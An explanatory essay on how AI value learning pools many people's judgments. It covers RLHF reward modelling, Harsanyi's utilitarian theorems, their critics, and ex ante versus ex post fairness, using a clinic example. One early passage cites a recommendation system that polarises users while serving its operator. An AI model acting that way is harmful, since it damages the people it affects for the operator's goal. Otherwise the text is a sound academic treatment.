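# Adding up welfare or weighting its distribution when AI learns values from many people

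## How a machine can learn values from many people

Developers rarely write down in full what an AI system should value. Instead, they train it on choices and judgments collected from people. People differ, but a system that serves many of them usually has one policy, a rule that determines how it responds in each situation. For example, some patients want a chatbot to state the odds of a bad diagnosis plainly, while others want the odds softened or left out, so a single default gives some patients an answer they don't want.

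The simplest way to settle such a conflict is to add up welfare. The machine estimates how good each policy's possible outcomes would be for each person, weights them by their probability, and picks the policy with the largest total, or *expected welfare*. Economists and philosophers have argued about this rule since the 1950s, when the economist John Harsanyi derived it from a few assumptions about rational choice. Critics hold that a good rule must also consider how benefits, harms and the chances of them are distributed among people.

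Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned when its goals include the welfare of everyone it affects. A recommendation system that keeps people on a social network, as its operator wants, and polarises them in the process is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Social alignment involves combining people's interests, and so does direct alignment, because the usual way to teach a system its operator's goals relies on the pooled judgments of many people.

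### Preference training

The usual way is *preference training*, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models from before ChatGPT. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes a procedure that still shows the parts of RLHF clearly.

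The developer first collects comparisons from labelers, people paid to judge outputs. A labeler reads a prompt and several responses and marks which are better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Comparisons are popular because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. Comparisons also lose information. Some early projects asked labelers how strongly they preferred a response, on an eight-point scale, but kept only which response won, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

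Next the developer fits a *reward model*. This is typically a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Write each strength as e^r, where r is the score, and divide top and bottom by the numerator. The result depends only on A's lead over B, d = r(A) − r(B):

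P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. To fit the model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). A pair adds a large penalty if the rejected response scores much higher than the chosen one, and fitting moves the two scores to reduce that penalty.

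In the third step the developer trains the policy against the reward model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the quantity to maximise as

expected score − (1/β) × KL(new policy, starting model).

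KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each response would be proportional to its original probability times e^(βr).

Then the developer deploys the result, and everyone who uses the product talks to the same model.

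RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the form of a useful answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Judgments by AI models also replace some of the human ones, though outsiders do not know the proportions for the latest systems. Preference training is left largely with style and subtler preferences that have no correct answer to check against, where people have the most room to differ.

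### Where the combining happens

A rule for weighing one person against another enters when the developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits one score per response, although it is not stated in any of the four steps. Suppose 100 labelers compare a plain answer about a diagnosis with a softened one, and 60 choose the plain one. In the best fit, the plain answer scores higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 labelers were torn and each would pick the plain answer six times out of ten. The Bradley–Terry formula describes labelers who are torn in this way. If 60 labelers instead firmly prefer the plain answer and 40 firmly prefer the softened one, the gap is a compromise that doesn't match any labeler's view.

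Training the policy can then turn the compromise into a lopsided result. With β at 10 and a starting model that gives both answers equal chances, the optimal policy produces the plain answer at odds of about 58 to 1. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the scores can become large in the policy's behaviour.

Most RLHF methods treat disagreement among labelers as noise around a single true reward function, and *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) still describes this as the norm. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) divides preference modelling into two problems, predicting how people would judge responses that nobody has rated and deciding how to aggregate their judgments. Researchers have worked almost exclusively on prediction, which is reasonable as long as people do not genuinely disagree. When they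 do, the loss function determines the collective choice by default, a point central to the account of alignment in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that this is not society's choice if the labelers are an unrepresentative group of contractors.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, they had a single labeler judge most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where people disagreed. They also wrote that following the average labeler might be wrong for text that mainly affects a minority group, whose members' preferences might deserve more weight, but they did not say how much more.

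### Utility, welfare and prospects

A *preference* is an ordering of options, such as Ann's ranking of tea above coffee. A *utility function* represents that ordering with numbers, giving higher numbers to the options she prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the numbers can represent more than the order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function U such that she ranks gambles by *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of U over the outcomes. Her choices do not determine the unit or zero point of U. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018) that aU + b describes the same choices as U for any positive a and any b, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures.

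This freedom becomes a problem when the numbers are added across people. Suppose option X gives Ann 3 and Bob 1, and option Y gives Ann 1 and Bob 2. X has the larger sum, 4 against 3. Tripling Bob's numbers changes nothing about his choices, but Y then wins by 7 to 6. A sum makes sense only with an *interpersonal comparison*, a reason to think that one unit for Ann is as much as one unit for Bob.

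*Welfare* means how well things go for a person. It can differ from what the person prefers, since people sometimes want what is bad for them, and from a reward model's scores, which only predict choices. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, assumes that welfare numbers are comparable between people and lets them represent any notion of advantage, subjective or objective, that the person judging considers relevant. Much of the dispute over adding up welfare starts from that assumption.

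A *social welfare function* is a rule that scores each option by the welfare of everyone it affects. The sum is one such rule, and for a fixed population the average ranks options in the same order. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. A rule that multiplies welfare instead of adding it favors the first response, since with two people the products are 4 and 3.

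Most real choices have uncertain results. A *prospect* describes such an option by listing what each person gets in each possible state of the world. One can judge it *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the state, or *ex post*, by the distribution of welfare in each outcome once the state is known. For example, when a medical trial assigns two treatments at random, patients whom the doctors cannot tell apart have equal chances beforehand, but some of them end up with the worse treatment. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) cites such trials as a sign that societies will sometimes accept equal treatment ex ante without equal treatment ex post.

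### Risk, inequality and ignorance

In *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, Gajdos and Maurin (2004) imagine a country that could open to trade. Without trade, workers in two equally large sectors earn $1,000 a month whatever happens. With trade, one sector still earns $1,000, while the other earns $1,500 in good times and $600 in bad. If the government refuses to open to trade, the reason could be that the workers dislike risking their wages, that the government dislikes the gap trade would create between the sectors, or that it has no clear idea what an extra $500 would do for anybody. The refusal alone does not show which reason applies, so an AI system that learned from a record of such refusals could infer the wrong one.

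A person's aversion to risk concerns her own life. Ann may prefer a certain $40 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing, because the first dollars do more for her than the later ones. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility already reflects this by giving $40 more than half the utility of $100, if getting nothing has a utility of zero. On that scale she is indifferent, by construction, between a certain utility of 5 and a coin toss between 10 and 0. If welfare is measured on the same scale, a planner who subtracts more for her dislike of risk counts it twice.

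A planner who is averse to inequality prefers 5 each for Ann and Bob to 10 for Ann and 0 for Bob, even when both results are certain. Gajdos and Maurin give their planner two separate orderings, one for prospects that everyone shares alike and one for distributions without uncertainty. Neither represents any individual's own attitude to risk. The planner can therefore be cautious about shared gambles but tolerate inequality, or the reverse.

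Uncertainty about what people want is a gap in the designer's knowledge. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, an even split in the comparisons fits two populations equally well, one in which everyone is indifferent and one in which two halves hold strong and opposite preferences. Under mild conditions on the population, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can tell these cases apart. The outcome of a fair coin toss is uncertain in a different way, because asking more questions can't help predict it. A designer can express both kinds of uncertainty as probabilities, but being unsure what a person wants does not make that person's life riskier.

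### Four options for Ann and Bob

A small example can isolate the planner's problem from personal risk aversion and ignorance about people's wishes. Ann and Bob face two equally likely states of the world, and everyone knows the probabilities. Economists call this *risk*, as in roulette, and use *uncertainty* for cases like a horse race, where people must estimate the probabilities themselves. The numbers are welfare on a common scale, with Ann's first.

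For example, an AI system might schedule care for two patients at a clinic with one free place for a good treatment. It has four options. *Fixed* gives the place to Ann, one of the patients. *Lottery* decides who gets it by a coin toss. *Common risk* gives both patients a new treatment that works for both or for neither. *Safe* gives both the ordinary treatment, which helps a little.

| Option | State 1 (Ann, Bob) | State 2 (Ann, Bob) | Expected sum |
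|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Lottery | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 10 |
| Common risk | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 10 |
| Safe | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 8 |

Fixed, Lottery and Common risk go back to *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997), which uses 1 instead of 10. Gajdos and Maurin use the same three cases. The names and the coin come from Fleurbaey's paper.

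Fixed and Lottery each add up to 10 in either state, so both have an expected sum of 10, though in Lottery the coin flip determines who receives it. Common risk adds up to 20 or 0 with equal chances, so its expected sum is also 10. Safe adds up to 8 in either state.

It makes no difference whether one averages first or adds first. Under Lottery, Ann can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and so can Bob, which makes 10. Adding within each state gives 10 and 10, and their average is again 10. In general, with p(s) for the probability of state s and w(i, s) for the welfare of person i in that state,

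Σᵢ Σₛ p(s) w(i, s) = Σₛ p(s) Σᵢ w(i, s).

*Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) uses the same fact, the linearity of expectation, to prove that an allocation with the largest sum ex ante also has the largest expected sum ex post. A planner who maximizes the sum therefore doesn't have to choose between judging ex ante and ex post.

Safe has the lowest expected welfare, and Fixed, Lottery and Common risk tie for the highest. A planner who wants a reason to choose among those three needs a criterion other than total welfare.

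## Harsanyi's two arguments for adding up welfare (1953–1955)

Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told people to add up everyone's happiness but never justified adding it rather than combining it some other way. Greaves adds that John Stuart Mill did not even say explicitly that it should be added. Harsanyi looked for a justification in the theory of choice under risk. His two arguments, published in 1953 and 1955, both depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions.

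### The axioms of expected utility

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four conditions on a ranking of prospects:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then A mixed with some chance of C is better than B mixed with the same chance of C.
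- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

A further assumption treats a gamble whose prizes are gambles as one simple gamble, with the probabilities multiplied out.

These axioms produce a utility scale. For Ann, we can set the utility of the good treatment at the clinic to 10 and the utility of no treatment to 0. There is exactly one probability at which a gamble between the good treatment and no treatment is as good for her as the ordinary treatment. If that gamble has a 40% chance of the good treatment, the ordinary treatment has a utility of 4.

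If a coin toss decides between the ordinary treatment and the good one, independence lets Ann replace the ordinary treatment with its equivalent gamble, which gives her a ½ × 40% + ½ × 100% = 70% chance of the good treatment. The coin toss therefore has a utility of 7, the average of 4 and 10. This averaging comes from multiplying and adding probabilities and requires no assumption about pleasure or satisfaction.

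Suppose for now that the numbers in the four options are utilities of this kind for Ann and Bob.

### An equal chance of being anyone

If a poor person recommends an income distribution that favors the poor, nobody else can tell whether she is being fair or selfish. That suspicion has no basis if she doesn't know whether she is poor or rich. William Vickrey published an argument along these lines in 1945. Harsanyi sketched his own version in a two-page note, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), and turned it into a theorem only in later work. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, places both men in an older tradition that takes impartiality as the mark of a moral judgment.

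The finished argument has three premises. The first is that one policy is better than another exactly when an *impartial observer*, who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would prefer it. The second is that the observer's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The third, the *acceptance principle*, is that when the observer imagines being Ann, she takes on Ann's tastes as well as Ann's circumstances, so she ranks prospects in Ann's place just as Ann does.

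For two people the derivation is short. Under any policy, the observer has a 50% chance of living with it as Ann and a 50% chance of living with it as Bob. Because she satisfies the axioms, her utility for the policy is

½ × (her utility for being Ann under it) + ½ × (her utility for being Bob under it).

By the acceptance principle, her utility for being Ann ranks gambles as Ann's own utility does. Two expected-utility scales for the same ranking can differ only in their unit and zero point, so her utility for being Ann is Ann's own utility, possibly rescaled. The same holds for Bob. With n people and suitable scales, the observer ranks policies by

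W = (1/n)(U₁ + … + Uₙ).

This average is the observer's expected utility, where the probabilities are her chances of being each person. It is 5 for Fixed, Lottery and Common risk, and 4 for Safe.

The rescaling affects how much each person's welfare counts. Suppose Ann and Bob each rate their own worst outcome 0 and their own best outcome 1. The observer has to place all four outcomes on one scale. She might put Ann's worst and best at 0.1 and 0.9, and Bob's at 0.2 and 0.6. Going from worst to best then adds 0.8 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob, so a unit on Ann's scale counts twice as much as a unit on Bob's, even though the observer was equally likely to be either of them. She compares their welfare by imagining both lives.

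Critics doubt that anyone has this ability. Mongin and Pivato remark that Alice can take on some of Cleopatra's preferences but presumably not all of them. An observer who sets aside all her own preferences may also no longer be anyone in particular, which makes it unclear whose judgment the argument relies on.

Equal chances are also an assumption, based on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns possibilities equal probabilities when nothing favors one over another. John Rawls later rejected this principle for choices behind the veil of ignorance. If observers instead form their own probabilities of being each person, they arrive at different weighted averages, and nothing in the argument determines which one to use. The observer's attitude to risk raises a similar problem. Simon Grant and colleagues let her treat the chance of being Ann differently from the risks Ann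 faces. They derive the more general rule f₁(U₁) + … + fₙ(Uₙ), where each f is increasing but need not be linear.

### From unanimity to a sum

Harsanyi's 1955 argument doesn't ask anyone to imagine being somebody else. He later called its philosophical assumptions "almost trivial". The *aggregation theorem*, as economists now call it, also has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
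- The planner's ranking satisfies them as well.
- The planner respects *ex ante Pareto*. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi took the individual rankings to be people's preferences. The philosopher John Broome reads them as rankings of what is better for each person, and the mathematics is the same. Everybody uses the same probabilities. The theorem's conclusion is that the planner ranks prospects by

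W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where every weight a is positive and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

The clinic's options show why this holds for two people. Write V(a, b) for the planner's utility when Ann gets a and Bob gets b for certain, and set V(0, 0) = 0. Lottery and Common risk both give Ann a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 0, and both give Bob the same. Since the two options are equally good for each person, ex ante Pareto makes them equally good overall. The planner's utility for either option is an average over the two states, so

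½V(10, 0) + ½V(0, 10) = ½V(10, 10) + ½V(0, 0),

and therefore

V(10, 10) = V(10, 0) + V(0, 10).

The value of treating both patients well equals the value of treating only Ann well plus the value of treating only Bob well. The same reasoning works if we replace 10 with any numbers a and b, so V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

It remains to link V(a, 0) to Ann's own scale. Ann is indifferent between 4 for certain and a 40% chance of 10. If Bob gets 0 in both cases, he is indifferent as well, and so the planner must be. Hence V(4, 0) = 0.4 × V(10, 0). By the same reasoning V(a, 0) is always a times a constant, which we can call w(A), and V(0, b) is b times a constant w(B). Putting the pieces together gives

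V(a, b) = w(A) × a + w(B) × b.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the sum mainly to expected utility, because averaging over states is already a kind of addition. Ex ante Pareto extends that addition to people, so the planner can't care whether Ann and Bob are lucky in the same state, as in Common risk, or in different states, as in Lottery, since each person's prospects are the same in both cases. Most later disputes about distribution go back to this step.

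The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Michael Resnik noticed in 1983 that Harsanyi had relied on this without saying so. Other proofs do not use the assumption, but they need linear algebra and do not always give a unique set of weights.

### Weights and comparisons between people

The premises allow very unequal weights. A planner who gives Ann a weight of 5 and Bob a weight of 1 satisfies all of them. With these weights, Fixed scores 50, Lottery and Common risk each score 30, and Safe scores 24. So the theorem alone doesn't produce the three-way tie at the top.

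The planner also cannot decide to make the weights equal, because equal weights have no meaning until she has compared a unit of Ann's utility with a unit of Bob's. And if Ann and Bob have identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 0.5 and 1.5.

Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that each planner would have her own weights. He later chose utility scales that made the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that no premise of the theorem justifies this choice. Harsanyi also claimed in the 1955 paper that rational impersonal preferences lead to the plain average "without any additional ethical postulates", a phrase quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. That claim relies on the observer having an equal chance of being anyone, which is not a premise of the aggregation theorem.

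Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead add a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Then V(10, 0) = V(0, 10), the weights are equal, and Fixed ties with Lottery and Common risk. We can apply this principle only if we can already tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off. According to Nebel, Broome thinks the theorem's conclusion itself provides a basis for comparing people's welfare. On this view, when we judge that a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Bob, we are also judging how large the two benefits are. This removes the need for a separate method of comparison, but it makes it hard to describe a planner who sees that two benefits are the same size and still favors Ann.

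### Whether utility measures welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which would apply even if everyone accepted equal weights. Utilitarians want to add welfare, but Harsanyi's sum adds von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices among gambles. Sen and Weymark questioned whether these utilities measure welfare.

Suppose the numbers in the four options measure welfare, and Ann and Bob are averse to risk in welfare itself, so each one's utility is the square root of their welfare. A half chance of 10 then has an expected utility of about 1.6, while 4 for certain has a utility of 2, so both prefer Safe to Common risk. Safe also has the largest sum of expected utilities, 4 against about 3.2 for each of the others, so a planner with equal weights who satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises will choose it. Yet Safe has the lowest expected welfare.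 The premises therefore don't imply that a planner should maximise expected welfare, unless utility rises in a straight line with welfare.

Sen concluded that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". Weymark added that even the linearity depends on which numbers represent people's preferences. If a utility function U is never negative and ranks Ann's prospects correctly, its cube ranks them correctly too. A planner who records everyone's cubed utilities must take cube roots before adding, so her formula is no longer a plain sum, although she ranks every prospect exactly as before.

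Harsanyi never really answered this. He replied that Sen would have planners add up utilities in practice while refusing to call them welfare, and described this as a "camouflage operation". Greaves agrees that he missed the point but thinks he had good reason to. If we can rank boxes by size, "twice as big" could still refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and it has no definite meaning until someone chooses. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was in the same position before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but no single scale settled how much better. On this view, von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is one way to settle it, and Harsanyi was entitled to use it. If she is right, the square-root case just gives two ways of numbering the same treatments, and there is no further fact that Safe contains less welfare than Common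 risk.

Other ways of measuring welfare also have problems. Health economists sometimes ask how many people would need to receive a small improvement to match a large improvement for one person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that this method already assumes benefits to different people add up. Another method counts the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can notice, which implies that a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income.

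Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take the opposite approach and grant Sen an independent measure of welfare. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, and they assume she can extend this ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. His theorem then implies that a weighted sum of utilities ranks certain outcomes the same way total welfare does. The two rankings can agree everywhere only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of his or her welfare. Suppose instead that utility were the square root of welfare. Total welfare makes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) equally good. A weighted sum of square roots makes the first two equal only if the weights are equal, and then it scores (5, 5) higher, at about 4.5 against 3.2. Because utility must be a straight-line function of welfare,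 any other planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

This is a good answer to the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism. It is less useful for showing that Ann and Bob are neutral about risks to their welfare, because if they are cautious, the classical utilitarian cannot extend her ranking in the way Fleurbaey and Mongin assume. She then has to give up either ex ante Pareto or the axioms.

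One could also close the gap with *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, the claim that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. It implies that a coin toss that would either double one's welfare or reduce it to nothing is just as good as keeping what one has, and Broome finds it implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending it indirectly. Given impartiality, the theorem implies that everyone's good reflects the same attitude to risk, and neutrality stands out as the symmetrical one. But a critic could equally take this required agreement as a reason to doubt the premises.

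The Sen–Weymark objection shows that utility might not measure welfare. Mongin and Pivato warn against concluding from this that it doesn't, a claim that would need separate support. They also point out that much of Harsanyi's result still holds. Even if we measure people's utilities on curved scales, the planner's ranking still comes from a sum with one term per person, so trade-offs within a group don't depend on how well off people outside it are.

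### When people disagree about the odds

Harsanyi assumes that the planner, Ann and Bob all assign the same probabilities, which is reasonable for a coin toss but not for most forecasts. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if someone's ranking of uncertain prospects meets certain axioms, it determines a single set of probabilities as well as a utility function. In 1995 Philippe Mongin studied the aggregation theorem in Savage's framework. He assumed that Ann, Bob and the planner all satisfy Savage's axioms, that the planner respects ex ante Pareto, and that Ann and Bob rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. Under these assumptions, he proved that if Ann and Bob have different utility functions, they must have identical probabilities.

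A small case shows the conflict. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain on Friday, and Bob thinks the chance is 20%. The clinic can offer Ann the good treatment only if it rains or only if it stays dry, and Bob gets nothing either way. Ann prefers the offer that depends on rain. Bob is indifferent, so by ex ante Pareto the planner must prefer it too. If q is the planner's own probability of rain, then

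q × V(10, 0) > (1 − q) × V(10, 0),

which means that q is above ½. Now let the clinic make the same pair of offers to Bob, with nothing for Ann. Bob prefers the offer that depends on dry weather, so the planner must prefer it as well, and q has to be below ½. No probability meets both conditions, whatever the weights.

Differing beliefs cause trouble whatever q the planner chooses. Suppose the clinic will treat Ann if it rains and Bob if it stays dry. Each of them expects 8 from this plan, so both prefer it to a plan that gives each of them 6 for certain. But the weather plan produces a total of 10 whether or not it rains, while the certain plan produces 12. Ann and Bob both prefer the weather plan only because they disagree about the chance of rain, and at most one of them can be right. Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people should have final authority over their tastes but not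 over matters of fact, which is a reason to reject ex ante Pareto when beliefs differ.

If Ann and Bob have the same probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem holds again. If they have the same utilities but different probabilities, the planner can satisfy the axioms by averaging their probabilities. When both differ, she has to judge by people's prospects, judge by outcomes using her own probabilities, or find a compromise. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell later studied the same problem for an AI system that serves several people with different beliefs.

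### What has to go if distribution counts

Harsanyi's framework allows some concern for inequality. If utility is a curved function of welfare, as in the square-root case, the planner prefers (5, 5) to (10, 0), and a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Philosophers call this *prioritarianism*. But people's own caution about risk limits this extra weight. If Ann and Bob are neutral about risks to their welfare, a planner who follows Harsanyi must be neutral about inequality between them.

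Suppose they are neutral. Both patients would then prefer Common risk to Safe, so a planner who prefers Safe because it rules out both getting nothing has to reject ex ante Pareto. She also has to reject it if she prefers Common risk to Lottery because Common risk always leaves the patients equal. Each patient has the same chances under both options, and the equality she values isn't part of either patient's prospects.

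Other views of distribution conflict with a third argument of Harsanyi's, which he adopted from Marcus Fleming and which uses no probabilities. Its main premise is *separability*: if two outcomes differ only in how Ann and Bob fare, then which is better doesn't depend on how well off anyone else is. Rules that weight people by rank break this condition, because the welfare of someone the choice doesn't affect can change which outcome scores higher. Suppose a planner gives the worst-off of three people a weight of 5, the next a weight of 3 and the best-off a weight of 1. She must choose between 2 for Ann with 8 for Bob, and 3 for Ann with 6 for Bob. If a third person, Cat, has 0 in both outcomes, the second outcome scores higher, by 15 to 14. If Cat has 10 in both, the first scores higher, by 44 to 43.

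A planner can also object to Fixed because it gives Bob no chance. Preferring Lottery does not violate ex ante Pareto, since Lottery is better for Bob and worse for Ann. But if the planner regards (10, 0) and (0, 10) as equally good, expected utility theory implies that any gamble between them is exactly as good as either one. To prefer the coin toss, the planner has to give up the independence axiom for social choices, as the economist Peter Diamond proposed in 1967.

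## Diamond's lottery and the choice between fair chances and fair outcomes (from 1967)

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, imagined a planner who must give one indivisible good to one of two people with equal claims to it. The planner can choose the recipient outright or toss a fair coin. Diamond judged the coin toss better because it gives both people a "fair shake". Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, restate the case with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. At the clinic, Diamond would judge Lottery better than Fixed.

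Many people share it. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge thought that lots should have decided who had to go, because this was the fairest method and guarded against partiality. But the second reason applies only when the person choosing might be biased, and Diamond's planner is impartial. Mongin and Pivato relate an example from the economist Mark Machina that comes closer to Diamond's point. A mother with one present and two children could give it to either child, but she would rather draw lots.

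### The clash with state dominance

*State dominance* is the principle that if one prospect's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, the first prospect is at least as good overall. In state 1, Fixed and Lottery both lead to (10, 0). In state 2, Fixed leads to (10, 0) and Lottery to (0, 10), and these are equally good because Ann and Bob have equal claims. Each option is therefore at least as good as the other in both states, so state dominance implies that they are equally good overall, which Diamond denies.

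Expected utility theory implies state dominance, since two options with equally good outcomes in every state have the same expected utility. A planner who agrees with Diamond therefore violates one of the premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, so the theorem no longer commits her to adding up people's welfare.

Giving up the independence axiom, as Diamond proposed, is not enough to rank Lottery above Fixed if state dominance remains. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the two tie under any theory that values each outcome without regard to its chance and then combines the values, whatever attitude to risk or inequality the theory includes.

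In 1975 Harsanyi replied that planners must meet the same standards of rationality as everybody else. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because Diamond's case is a test of what those standards are. But Sen had earlier noticed a limit to the case. To call (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good, the planner has to compare how well off Ann and Bob are, but to add up welfare she only has to compare their gains and losses.

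### Equal expectations or equal results

A planner who cares about distribution can apply that concern at two points. An *ex ante* function first works out what each person can expect and then looks at how those expectations are distributed. An *ex post* function first looks at the distribution in each state and then averages over the states. With E for the average over states, a for Ann's welfare and b for Bob's, simple versions are

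ex ante: f(E a) + f(E b)

ex post: E[f(a) + f(b)].

If f is a straight line, both reduce to expected welfare. If f flattens as welfare rises, as the square root does, both favour the person who has less. Ann and Bob each expect 5 under Lottery, so with the square root the ex ante score is √5 + √5, or about 4.47. In either state, the ex post score is √10 + √0, or about 3.16.

| Option | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
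|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Lottery | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Common risk | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 |

Only the ex ante function matches Diamond's judgment. Neither function distinguishes Lottery from Common risk. The ex ante function gives both the same value because each person's expectations are the same under both. The ex post function does too, because it adds one term for Ann and one for Bob, so it makes no difference whether they are lucky in the same state.

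Even an ex ante planner does not always want a lottery. By her square-root function, giving Ann the treatment outright is as good as giving both patients 2.5 for certain, because √10 = √2.5 + √2.5. Ann and Bob are neutral about risk here, so each values a half chance of the treatment at 5. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that if a planner respects ex ante Pareto and people share one attitude to risk, she prefers the lottery exactly when this equal certain amount (2.5) is less than the value each person places on a half chance (5). If Ann and Bob disliked risk so much that they valued a half chance at only 2, she would do better to give one of them the treatment outright.

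### What each family gives up

Lottery and Safe show a flaw in each family. The ex post function ranks Safe above Lottery, 4 against 3.16, although Ann and Bob each expect 5 from Lottery and only 4 from Safe. It therefore violates ex ante Pareto. Its defenders reply that the planner already knows one of the two patients will end up with nothing under Lottery, and that expectations hide this.

That reply doesn't apply to the choice between Safe and Common risk, because neither option ever produces inequality. Both patients expect more from Common risk, yet the ex post function still ranks Safe higher. A planner who follows it is more cautious on the patients' behalf than they are themselves, and Fleurbaey calls this kind of paternalism hard to justify.

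The ex ante function ranks Lottery above Safe, 4.47 against 4. But when outcomes are certain, it ranks both (10, 0) and (0, 10) below (4, 4). The planner therefore chooses Lottery knowing that, however the coin lands, she will consider the result worse than what Safe would have given. This violates state dominance more seriously than Diamond's own case, where the outcomes were equally good.

Fleurbaey gives a larger example in which climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse. In both cases the distribution of welfare ends up much worse than it would without climate change. If nobody's expected welfare falls, climate change counts as harmless under an ex ante function. Fleurbaey defends state dominance by imagining an omniscient adviser who ranks outcomes as the planner does. At the clinic, this adviser would recommend Safe whichever way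 the coin was going to land, so the planner already knows the advice and can follow it.

A supporter of Diamond could answer that the adviser considers only results, while the planner also values fair chances. This explains the preference for Lottery over Fixed, but not for Lottery over Safe, because Safe also treats the two patients equally. The only other reason to choose Lottery is that both patients expect more from it, so the case for the ex ante function here depends on ex ante Pareto.

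The families can also rank the same two options in opposite ways when total welfare is the same. In an example by the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one option gives Ann 3 and Bob 1 for certain, and the other uses a coin toss to give 4 to one of them and 0 to the other. The toss gives both an equal expectation of 2 but makes the results more unequal. Adler and Sanchirico side with the ex post view. They note that it typically supports spending more to prevent pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which threaten everybody with a small probability but harm a few people very badly.

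Another difficulty with ex post functions is that they need a settled list of final outcomes. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse argue that an outcome under one description is an uncertain prospect under a more detailed one. In their example, as reported by Mongin and Pivato, an ex post planner's preference between two options flips back and forth as she keeps refining the description.

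### Tossing the coin again

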